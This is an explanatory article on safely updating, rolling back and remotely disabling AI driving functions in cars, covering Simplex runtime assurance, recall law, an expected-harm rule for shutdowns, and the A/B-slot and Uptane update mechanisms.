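# Safe rollback and remote disablement of AI components in physical products

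## What it means to update, roll back or disable an AI component in a physical product

An AI component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of rules written by a programmer. Examples include the software that finds lane markings in a car's camera images and the software that plans a robotaxi's path through a junction. After a product is sold, its maker can send a new version of this software by radio (an over-the-air update, or OTA update), restore an earlier version (a rollback), or switch off a function with a command from outside the product (remote disablement). Any of these changes can remove one hazard and create another, because the product may be moving, carrying people or doing a job that its user needs done. Aircraft, industrial machines and medical devices raise the same problem, but most of the public record concerns cars.

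### Where the AI sits in a car

A car with driving automation starts with data from its sensors. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a summary by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes what each kind of sensor contributes. Cameras read signs and traffic light colours, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. Many ordinary cars use fewer sensors.

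Perception software then turns the raw signals into a list of things on the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes one example, a traffic-sign detector. The software first cleans up the camera image and may reject it if it is too dark or noisy. A trained model draws a box round each object, and a classifier labels each box. The results go into a database that tracks where each object is and where it is heading. Decision software reads the database and chooses an action, which the control electronics carry out. The trained part is a small section in the middle of this process, but an error there can affect every later step. If the classifier mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign, the car can stop unexpectedly in front of other drivers even though its brakes are working correctly.

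A car's steering and brakes have their own small computers, called electronic control units, which take commands over the car's internal message network. Some designs put a guard between the trained model and those units. One example is openpilot, comma.ai's open-source system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes its guard, a separate circuit board that lets control messages through only while cruise control is on, cuts them off when the driver touches the brake, and caps how strongly they can act. Under the steering limit given on the company's *Safety* page, the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre sideways. No neural network runs on the board, so the developers tell users that they can swap the driving model and keep this protection. The board does still enforce its limits after a swap, but it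 doesn't stop a model from braking for no reason within the permitted force. Waymo has a more ambitious guard, a second AI-based system on board that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

Manufacturers differ in how much they rely on a single model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for an "end-to-end" design, in which one model turns camera images into driving commands, but also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned of the risks of relying on such a model, though he was speaking about competitors. The design affects how engineers can undo a change. If sign detection is a separate module, they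 can replace it and leave the rest alone. In an end-to-end model, the fault is in the same trained weights as everything else the car can do, so they have to replace the whole model or constrain its output from outside.

The last parts of the system are the radio link and the maker's servers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains models too large to run in a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller ones that fit. It releases an improved version to the cars only after a safety review. A maker's servers may also hold backend settings, which change how a car behaves without new software. The software that drives the car from moment to moment runs on board, so a car that loses its radio link can keep driving, but nobody can then stop it remotely.

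### Five responses to one fault

Suppose a maker sells a car with a lane-keeping function that continuously steers along the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. The maker sends an update, and some cars begin to brake hard on an empty motorway because the new perception model mistakes a bridge's shadow for a stopped lorry. Hawkins describes the danger of such false detections, which make a rear-end collision more likely by causing a car to stop for no reason.

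The maker can write a newer version that corrects the fault, which engineers call a forward fix. Owners keep the function. But someone has to find the cause, retrain or patch the model, and test the result, and the cars will keep braking under bridges until then unless the maker takes another step.

A rollback is quicker in theory because the older version already exists and has a track record on the road. However, it also brings back every fault that the newer version fixed, and it helps only if the older version doesn't have the fault that prompted the rollback. If the model has always misread shadows, for example, returning to an earlier version won't solve the problem.

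Disabling the function immediately stops the false braking, but it also stops the automated steering and distance-keeping. The owner can still drive the car without them. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how often the function braked wrongly and how often it prevented a crash, and the maker may have to decide before it knows either number.

Scope restriction, an option between full service and none, keeps a function on only for certain roads, weather, speeds or tasks. The maker might disable lane-keeping on motorways with overhead bridges, or allow it only at night, when bridges cast no shadow. This option disrupts the owner least, but the maker must understand the fault well enough to set the right limits, which is often impossible early in an investigation.

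Finally, the maker could immobilise the whole vehicle, so that it will not start or comes to a halt. This would be excessive for a fault in lane-keeping, because a human can still drive the car. In a driverless taxi, switching off the driving software has nearly the same effect as immobilising the vehicle, because no one on board can take the wheel.

Makers can combine these measures, for example by disabling the function tonight and sending a forward fix next month. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has written about such updates for over a decade, thinks remote access has changed how fast makers must choose more than what they choose between. He observes in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (2024) that makers may now have to decide in seconds, rather than weeks, whether to disable a defective feature, run it in a reduced "limp-home" mode, or leave it on until a fix is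 ready. They then have to decide how much to test the fix before sending it.

### Why a car is harder to revert than a website

A web company that ships a bad version can fix it for every later visitor by restoring the old one on its own servers. A car maker has to change the software in thousands or millions of cars, some of them in underground garages or in valleys without a signal. For a while, the fleet therefore runs a mixture of versions, and an order to disable a function reaches cars at different times. Private owners may also put off an installation or object to losing something they paid for. This is easier for robotaxi companies, since they can keep their own cars in the depot.

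Rolling back software can also affect a vehicle's legal approval. In countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle in a particular configuration before it goes on sale. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, covers updates that affect "type-approved characteristics" of cars already on the road, and the agency audits makers' procedures for handling updates. Restoring an old version changes the configuration just as installing a new one does, so if the approval now rests on the newer version, the older one may no longer match it.

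People also come to rely on a function. A driver may have planned a long night journey around lane-keeping, and someone with a medical device may have no substitute. The hardest complication is that a car may be travelling at motorway speed when the function goes off, so a person or another system has to take over immediately.

### Who takes over

The usual way to answer this comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to the human's intended role. A level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

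At Level 1 a feature steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. The invented lane-keeping function is Level 2. Systems that only nudge a drifting car back into its lane fall outside Levels 1 to 5, because they act momentarily and the driver still does the driving. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". The driver therefore takes over immediately when the function disengages. In an example from SAE International, a camera fails and can no longer detect lane markings, so the steering feature shows a warning and disengages at the same moment.

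Level 3 features do all the driving under limited conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Levels 4 and 5, no human has to respond, so the system itself must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. Level 4 features work only within set limits, such as one city, while Level 5 features work without such limits.

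The openpilot developers conclude from the Level 2 rule that "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is a sensible design principle, since it keeps engineers from building a car that depends on the software to stay in its lane, but it is less reliable as a claim about what happens on the road. SAE International defines the levels by the role that the design assigns to the driver, and notes that a driver who neglects to watch the road still holds that role. Switching off the automated steering in a bend is safe if the driver is attentive and has a hand on the wheel, but the level does not show whether this is the case.

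Driverless cars often rely on remote assistance, in which a person in an office gives information or advice to a car that has met a situation it cannot handle. SAE International's example is a car that stops for a large object in its lane until an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. This differs from remote driving, in which someone far away steers and brakes in real time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously, and the driving software can reject their advice. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. A staff this small cannot handle a software fault that affects the whole fleet at once. Even a surge of ordinary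 requests can exceed its capacity, as happened during a power blackout in December 2025, when Waymo cars waited at dark traffic signals for answers.

### When an update is a recall

Under American law, a recall is necessary when a vehicle fails to meet a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, a booklet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A safety defect poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. The maker must notify the agency and the owners and fix the problem free of charge. This legal meaning differs from everyday usage, in which a recall means driving the car back to the dealer. Most makers start recalls themselves, before the agency becomes involved.

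This definition doesn't depend on how the remedy reaches the car. Braking for no reason on a motorway would very probably count as an unreasonable risk, and an OTA update that fixes it would then be a recall, even though the owner doesn't have to take the car to a garage. An update that improves a function that is already reasonably safe is not a recall. Smith expects the line between the two to become more contentious as cars rely more on software.

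Some makers dislike the word "recall" for software fixes. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* reported that when Tesla corrected about 1.1 million cars by over-the-air update in 2022, its chief executive called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate". Smith would keep the legal term but distinguish physical recalls from virtual ones. He points out that an easy fix does not make the underlying danger less serious, though he grants that virtual recalls spare owners trouble and should reach close to 100 percent of the cars. He also finds the paperwork a little old-fashioned, because makers must still notify owners by first-class mail even if the cars already have the fix, as Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* explains.

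Software recalls are now routine, and many do not involve AI. Gunn (2026), in *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*, reported one that November over a defect in anti-lock brake software. Such cases are still relevant to AI components, because a manufacturer that changes conventional brake software in a car on the road faces much the same choices and can make the same mistakes.

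### What the evidence can show

Safety analysis works forward from a possible failure to the harm it could do. In Hawkins' example, engineers conclude that the sign detector must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Such analysis can expose a danger before anyone gets hurt, but its numbers depend on assumptions about speed, braking and road conditions. Engineering standards and regulations establish what an update system should be able to do and what a maker must do, but they do not show whether makers succeed in doing it.

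Recall filings are the best record of what makers did about real faults. They describe the defect, the affected cars and the remedy in the maker's own words, but a filing made before the remedy goes out contains no information about how drivers fared afterwards. Owners' complaints provide some of that information. NHTSA staff weigh the number and severity of complaints against how many vehicles the maker built and how long they have been on the road, and no fixed number triggers an investigation. Complaints are a good way to find faults that owners notice, such as sudden braking, but a poor way to identify crashes that a disabled function would have prevented.

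Failures of whole fleets show how cars, radio links and human assistants behave together under strain, which is hard to stage in a test. There have been few such failures, however, and the fullest accounts tend to come from the company concerned. Simulations can be repeated as often as needed. Waymo prefers "closed-loop" simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, to replaying recorded scenes, in which it cannot. The company also insists that no simulation replaces miles driven without a human. Waymo has an interest in this view because it has driven 200 million such miles, but the view is hard to dispute, since a simulator contains only what came from its builders or their data.

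Experiments with human drivers can measure how quickly people regain control when a function shuts off, but they usually involve short sessions with volunteers who know they are being studied. Crash statistics cover years of ordinary driving, but the people who buy or switch on a function may differ from those who do not. A security test in which a researcher stops a car from a laptop proves that such an attack is possible, but does not show how often criminals will use it.

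The record should improve for driverless cars. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which require makers to monitor and report how their cars perform after deployment and to fit each one with a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules don't cover the lane-keeping function in the invented example because it is driver assistance.

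## Safety analysis: when stopping is safe and when it is a hazard

Switching off a faulty function is safe only if the rest of the car, or the person in it, can manage without the function. Safety engineers have terms for this condition and a method, dating from the 1990s, for handing control from a complicated controller to a simple one. These are less help to a maker deciding whether to disable a function across a whole fleet, but simple arithmetic shows what that decision depends on.

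### What a system does after a fault

Engineers long used "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" loosely, so *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) proposed consistent definitions. After a fault, a fail-operational system keeps doing its job at full performance. A fail-degraded system keeps doing its job less well, like an engine in limp-home mode, which lets the driver continue at reduced speed. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and moves to a defined safe condition. If it cannot reach a safe condition, it is fail-unsafe. All of these definitions rely on the idea of a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk but may still pose some risk below that threshold.

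Each label applies to a particular fault in a particular part. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two motors on the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault, it stops exerting force, so motor A is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if B can supply only enough to steer safely at reduced performance. If the car had only one motor, it could not be steered after the same fault.

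The same distinction applies to software functions. Turning off lane-keeping is fail-safe if the driver is ready to steer, but turning off a moving robotaxi's driving software is fail-unsafe unless something else on board can stop the car.

ISO 26262 covers danger from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers danger from systems that work as built but whose specification or technology is inadequate, such as a perception model that mistakes a bridge's shadow for a lorry. ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 equated this state with an automated car's minimal risk condition. A technical report, ISO/TR 4804, distinguished the two, and Stolte and colleagues agree with it. The minimal risk condition is the state the safety mechanisms bring the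 car to, and the remaining risk there may be too high. Under the draft's wording, a car standing in the fast lane of a motorway could count as safe by definition.

The standards also leave the practical difficulty of detecting an AI component's errors. A broken motor can often signal its own failure, but a model that mistakes a shadow for a lorry gives no such signal. Something else, such as an onboard monitor or an engineer reading complaints, has to detect the error before the car can move to a safe state.

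### Where the car stops

Even the safest available place to stop may be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car which brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the possible stopping places on motorways and on slower roads. Their risk levels are illustrative, not measured, but their reasoning supports a rough ranking.

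Stopping in the lane is the least demanding option technically, because the car needs little more than working brakes. On a motorway it is usually the worst outcome, because traffic approaches from behind at high speed. It is usually less dangerous in a town, where the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles.

Stopping on the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk on a motorway, but the car must still be able to detect the shoulder and steer onto it. Even there, fast traffic passes close by, and the car may later have to rejoin it from a standstill.

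Leaving the road at the next exit or parking area takes the car out of fast traffic but requires several more minutes of driving with a fault. Finishing the trip avoids stranding anyone but means driving with the fault for even longer. Strictly speaking, finishing the trip is degraded operation, not a minimal risk condition, because the car does not stop.

Reaching a better stopping place therefore means driving further with the faulty equipment, and the right choice depends on what has failed. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies can sensibly drive to an exit, but if its perception model is detecting lorries that do not exist, it may be safer stopping on the shoulder, or even in its lane, because it would have to rely on the same model to go any further.

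Moving a car after it has stopped adds risks. Kröger and Brettin consider a remote operator who wants to move a stranded car from a motorway lane to the shoulder. The connection may drop halfway, the faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. Leaving the car in the lane and moving it may both be unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that perhaps the car should not drive itself at all on stretches of road with no acceptable place to stop, which would be a scope restriction imposed before anything goes wrong. They also cite Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who would judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars end up in it, how quickly someone resolves it, and how dangerous the car's position is.

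A comparison based on crash risk alone understates the harm of stopping in cities. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in the wrong place. In one, a car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. The car hit nothing, so a count of collisions would miss the harm. The collection relies on press and city reports, so it is good evidence that such obstruction happens but can't reliably show how often.

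### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Sometimes a person has no time to decide whether to intervene. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a small, trustworthy mechanism monitors a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when necessary. The controller in this case was the pilot, but the method suits neural networks equally well because the mechanism does not depend on how the controller works.

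The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, was first designed to solve a problem with software updates. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) observed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that factories and armed forces kept outdated software because a bad change could halt production or cause a disaster. The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority, but this made upgrades harder. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the others outvoted them, while upgrading the majority meant that a bug in the new version would make the whole system fail.

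Sha and colleagues proposed running the new version beside the old one. The system starts the new unit and gives it live data, but ignores its output until that output settles. It then switches over, and can return to the old unit automatically if the switch fails. Rollback needs no download because the old version is still in place. They demonstrated the idea with a computer balancing an upright pendulum, and invited audiences to insert bugs into the control program while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

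The fallback can be an old design with a long record. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal flight controller is complex and was new with the 777, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older one can handle.

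In a car, the trained controller would propose a command, such as holding the current speed, and a monitor would estimate where that command would take the car. If a simpler, verified controller could still bring the car to safety from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the simpler controller takes over and, typically, brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second. The fallback can be far simpler than the trained controller because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses, it doesn't have to do the same job. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can also change the trained controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. This is attractive for a maker that sends out frequent updates, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the trained controller.

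### Switching while recovery is still possible

The switching rule must trigger before a collision becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but no controller can prevent one. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which the car can keep obeying the rules. The monitor has to keep the car inside the smaller set.

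For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of that set is easy to calculate. If the car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a deceleration of *a*, and needs a time *t* to react, it must start its response at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with braking at 6 metres per second squared and a reaction time of a tenth of a second. It covers 3 metres before the brakes act and another 75 metres while stopping, so the monitor must hand over to the simple controller at least 78 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor waits until 70 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h, even though the simple controller brakes just as hard.

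The formula also shows how a physical fault can invalidate the guarantee. If worn brakes or a wet road halve the deceleration, the car needs 153 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 78 will switch far too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) notes that, in Simplex systems generally, a physical failure can change how the system moves, and the original design may then no longer work.

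A better fallback gives the trained controller more freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that this freedom is limited to the conditions from which the verified controller can provably recover. If engineers can prove recovery from only a small set of conditions, the monitor must intervene early and often. Jäger and colleagues enlarge this set by keeping several verified controllers available and switching between them according to the situation.

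Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small rover that a neural network steered down a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, and the speed limits prevented a collision. The design combines a restriction, a shutdown and a controlled return to service, but the tests took place in a laboratory corridor at low speed.

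### How the safeguard can fail

A monitor can miss a danger or report one that does not exist. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases in a driving simulator by making a trained driving model ignore a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected model crashed in all ten runs, while a verified obstacle detector stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, where no braking was needed, the same detector let the car finish only one route in ten. When the detector also used the model's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven in ten. A safeguard against missed obstacles can therefore cause needless braking, which is the fault the maker in the lane-keeping example is trying to fix.

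The fallback may also share the fault. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safeguard can use information from the trained model only if that information is independent of the part under supervision. If the safeguard and the supervised part share an earlier processing step, one error there can affect both. The probability of an unsafe result is zero in the original design, but with a shared step it becomes the chance that the error passes through the trained detector multiplied by the chance that it also reaches the safeguard. The guarantee assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still. In the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, one lidar supplied distances to both the neural network and the monitor, so a bad reading could cause errors in both. They also kept the side safety zones small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide.

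A correct warning is not enough if the fallback is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the failures that remained in simulated driving after a monitor was added. In all 30 failures it tabulates, the fallback activated but could not prevent the failure, so better detection would have done little to help.

Another problem is deciding when to return control to the trained model. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in traditional Simplex designs the fallback stays in charge indefinitely. Their design retrains the neural network and can switch it back on. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return once the system is safe and stable. Returning control is sensible after a passing disturbance, but if the cause is a bad update, the same model will fail again when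 the conditions recur.

A shutdown order from a maker's server lacks these protections unless someone builds them in. The server may not detect that a car is overtaking or in the middle of a bend. It would be safer for the car to carry out the order only once a driver or a fallback can take over.

### A rule for disabling a function

Simplex protects one car for a few seconds. The maker has to consider thousands of cars over days or weeks, and can compare the expected harm of each choice. Let *h*₁ be the harm per hour across the fleet while the faulty function remains on, and *h*₀ the harm per hour while it is off. Let *T* be the number of hours until a fix arrives, and *c* the one-off harm of switching over. Leaving the function on costs *h*₁*T*. Disabling it costs *h*₀*T* + *c*. Disabling therefore pays if

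(*h*₁ − *h*₀) × *T* > *c*.

This is an expected-value calculation, not a requirement of ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. Kröger and Brettin's operator faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, weighing the risk of staying put against the risk of moving. People still crash without the function, including in crashes it would have prevented, so *h*₀ is not zero. If *h*₀ is larger than *h*₁, the faulty function is still better than none, and the maker should leave it on while preparing a fix.

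Suppose the invented lane-keeping fault causes needless braking that raises the fleet's total from 0.004 injury crashes per hour without lane-keeping to 0.010 with it, and that a fix would take 14 days, or 336 hours. Disabling the function would then prevent about two injury crashes before the fix. If the maker waits until each car is parked, the switch may cause only about 0.1 crashes, among drivers who fail to notice the change. But if the maker disables the function in 5,000 moving cars and this causes one driver in a thousand to crash, *c* is 5. The table sets out the choices, using only illustrative numbers.

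| Choice | Crashes before the fix | Crashes from switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function on | 3.36 | 0 | 3.36 |
| Disable it when each car is next parked | 1.34 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| Disable it at once, even in moving cars | 1.34 | 5.00 | 6.34 |
| Restrict it, with limits that fit the fault | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| Restrict it, with limits that miss part of the fault | 2.02 | 0.10 | 2.12 |

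In this example, how the maker disables the function matters more than whether it does. Disabling it in parked cars is much better than leaving it on, but disabling it in moving cars is much worse. With a switching cost of 0.1, disabling the function is worthwhile only if the fix is more than about 17 hours away.

Scope restriction adds a third total to compare, *h*ᵣ*T* + *c*ᵣ, where *h*ᵣ is the harm per hour under the restriction and *c*ᵣ is the harm of introducing it. If the maker can identify the bridges that cause the false braking, it can disable the function there and keep it running where it prevents crashes, which brings the total below that of a complete shutdown. In the fifth row, the model also brakes for overhead signs, but the maker has not discovered this. The restriction then does more harm than disabling the function completely, though less than doing nothing. A maker that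 does not yet understand the fault therefore has good reason to disable the function first and switch to a restriction later.

### When many cars stop at once

For driverless cars, *c* can grow faster than the number of cars. One stopped robotaxi is a nuisance until a recovery crew removes it, but when many stop together, they wait for the same crews and remote staff. If crews can clear *m* cars an hour, the last of *n* cars waits *n*/*m* hours. The total waiting time is *n*(*n* + 1)/(2*m*), so ten times as many cars cause roughly a hundred times as much obstruction. If crews clear ten cars an hour, for example, ten stopped cars block the road for a combined 5.5 hours, 100 cars for 505 hours, and 1,000 cars for about 50,000 hours.

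Even this calculation leaves out how stopped cars obstruct one another. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis halted together in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked access to it. Kröger and Brettin note that a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for several. An ambulance can usually go round one blocked street, but it may have no other route if several are blocked at once.

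The operator can avoid most of this harm by withdrawing the fleet gradually. It stops accepting new passengers, lets each car finish its trip, and recalls the cars to the depot. If the withdrawal takes half an hour, *T* in the same rule is that extra half-hour of driving, and an immediate stop is better only if the faulty software would do more harm in that time than a fleet stopped in the road would. A fault that makes cars run red lights might meet this test, but occasional hard braking probably would not.

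### When nobody knows the harm rate

One objection to this formula is that a maker rarely knows *h*₁ when it has to decide. It may have a dozen complaints, no confirmed injuries, and no idea how many other drivers had the same experience but didn't report it, so its value for *h*₁ would be a guess.

But the maker only needs to know whether *h*₁ is above the break-even level, *h*₀ + *c*/*T*, which is about 0.0043 crashes per hour in the parked-car example. If the plausible estimates run from 0.006 to 0.05, they all lead to the same decision. The uncertainty affects the decision when the range includes the break-even level.

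Supporters of early action reply that the maker can disable the function now and restore it if the fault turns out to be minor. Suppose engineers see a 20 percent chance that the fault is severe, causing 0.040 crashes per hour, and an 80 percent chance that it is trivial, with 0.002 crashes per hour, which is lower than the rate without the function. They need 48 hours to find out. If they leave the function on, they can expect 0.46 crashes in that time, or 0.48 with a small allowance for disabling it later if the fault proves severe. If they disable it now in parked cars, they can expect 0.29, so acting early is safer even though the fault is probably trivial. But if the act of disabling the function itself causes five crashes, acting early leads to more than 5 expected crashes, compared with fewer than 1.5 for waiting.

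The reply is therefore sound when switching off does little harm but weak when it is dangerous, because a maker can restore a function but cannot undo a crash that the shutdown caused. Restoring the function is also another change, and some drivers may not realise it is back or may no longer trust it. The expected totals also treat all harm alike, while some people would give more weight to injuries that a faulty product causes than to those it fails to prevent.

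Disabling a function also cuts off evidence about it, since users stop reporting new problems. The maker can recover some of this evidence by running the model on live data with its output disconnected, a technique Sha and colleagues used for new software in 1995. Engineers could then count how often the model would have braked under a bridge when the road was clear. They would still have to estimate how many of those events would have ended in a collision.

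## How software is updated and rolled back inside a vehicle

To replace or withdraw a faulty function, a maker has to send a file to every affected car, and each car has to install it and still be able to start. Engineers have good methods for this, but these methods mostly guard against damaged files, failed installations and attackers. A perception model that makes a car brake for shadows can pass all these checks.

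### One update, step by step

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical lane-keeping function retrains its perception model. Engineers build a package containing the model, the code that runs it, and a list of the other software it needs. They compute a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and sign the hash with a secret key. Every car holds the matching public key, so it can check that the package came from the maker and arrived intact. The Uptane project, which develops an open standard for securing vehicle updates, recommends trying each update on a few reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest.

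The car tells the maker's server which software version each of its control units is running, and the server determines what to send. The car can download an update during a journey, but installation has stricter conditions. For example, the car may have to be standing still with its engine off and its doors closed, according to the *Specification of Vehicle Update and Configuration Management* from AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that writes common software specifications. The maker can also require the driver's approval. If a condition stops being met during installation, the car either waits or cancels the update, depending on how the maker configured it. Android devices can also postpone an update because their battery is low or they are not charging, according to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, which describes Android in general and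 not only cars.

Many systems have two complete sets of storage areas, called slots, for their system software and run from only one at a time. While the device runs from slot A, the installer marks slot B as unusable, so that an accidental restart cannot load a half-written system, and then writes the new version there. It reads the new version back, checks it against the expected hash, and marks slot B as the one to start from next time. The driver keeps using the old software until the restart.

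The vehicle version of Android treats the first restart as a trial. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Update Manager*, the system checks the new slot for corruption and holds any new user data at a checkpoint, where it can still discard the changes. If the check fails, the system restarts and tries again. After a set number of attempts (seven by default on one of Android's test devices), it returns to slot A. If all goes well, the program coordinating the update sends a commit command, which makes the new version and its data permanent and prevents a later return to the old slot.

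These checks establish that the software is intact and starts. The shadow fault would appear only when the car drove under a bridge on a sunny day, probably long after the commit. The maker could delay the commit, but a car that starts four times a day would use up seven starts in less than two days and then revert automatically, discarding any data its owner had saved in the meantime. Rolling back a fleet after a behavioural fault therefore usually means sending a second update containing the older software, which must pass the same checks.

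### How Uptane limits the damage from a break-in

A channel that can replace the driving software in a million cars is an obvious target for attackers. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a proposal for faster checking of car software, calls Uptane the current industry standard for protecting such channels. Uptane's designers assume that someone will eventually break into part of the system, so they divide the authority to change a car's software between two servers, called repositories.

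The Image repository holds the software and a signed description of each file. People manage it and keep the most important signing keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, where an intruder on the server cannot reach them. The Director repository decides which files each car should install. It must answer each car individually and immediately, so it runs automatically and most of its keys are online. The car's main update computer accepts a file only if the descriptions from both repositories match.

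An intruder who controls only the Director can choose among genuine files, but a control unit that performs the full checks will reject a malicious one. Theft of the offline keys is much more serious, and Uptane's developers recommend that the maker then update the affected cars by hand, for instance at a dealer. To reduce this risk, they suggest requiring several keys for each important signature, such as five of eight to change the list of trusted keys and three of four to approve software.

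Uptane also has checks against attacks that use only genuine files, as the table shows.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary software | Installs their own code | Signatures from enough trusted keys, and agreement between the repositories |
| Rollback | Installs an old version with a known security hole | Version numbers and release counters that may not go down |
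| Freeze | Keeps sending old update information, so the car misses newer versions | Expiry dates and a secure clock |
| Mix-and-match | Combines genuine versions that do not work together | A signed list of the versions released together |
| Wrong hardware | Sends a control unit software meant for another model | A hardware identifier in the file's description |
| Endless data | Fills a control unit's storage until it fails | A limit on the size of each download |

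Some control units are too slow for the full procedure. Uptane allows them to check only the Director's signature, so an attacker with the Director's key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on them. Checking signatures also burdens the maker's servers. According to *zk-ScalHard*, the Director must verify 100 signatures each time a car with 100 control units checks in.

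The Director can also send a setting that turns a feature on or off in a particular control unit. This would be a fast way to disable lane-keeping, but an intruder could also use it. For security-critical units, Uptane's developers therefore recommend putting such instructions in the Image repository, which is safer but makes them harder to change quickly.

### Why a car may be unable to go back

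A spare slot lets one computer return to its earlier software, but a new driving function may depend on several computers. Suppose the lane-keeping update also changes the brake controller to read distances in centimetres instead of metres. If only the perception computer is rolled back, it will send distances in metres again, and the brake controller will treat an obstacle 50 metres away as 50 centimetres away.

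AUTOSAR's *Specification of Update and Configuration Management* treats related software as a group. Before activation, the car checks that no required software is missing and that no packages conflict. It then activates the packages together. If verification fails, the only option is to return all the software involved to its previous versions.

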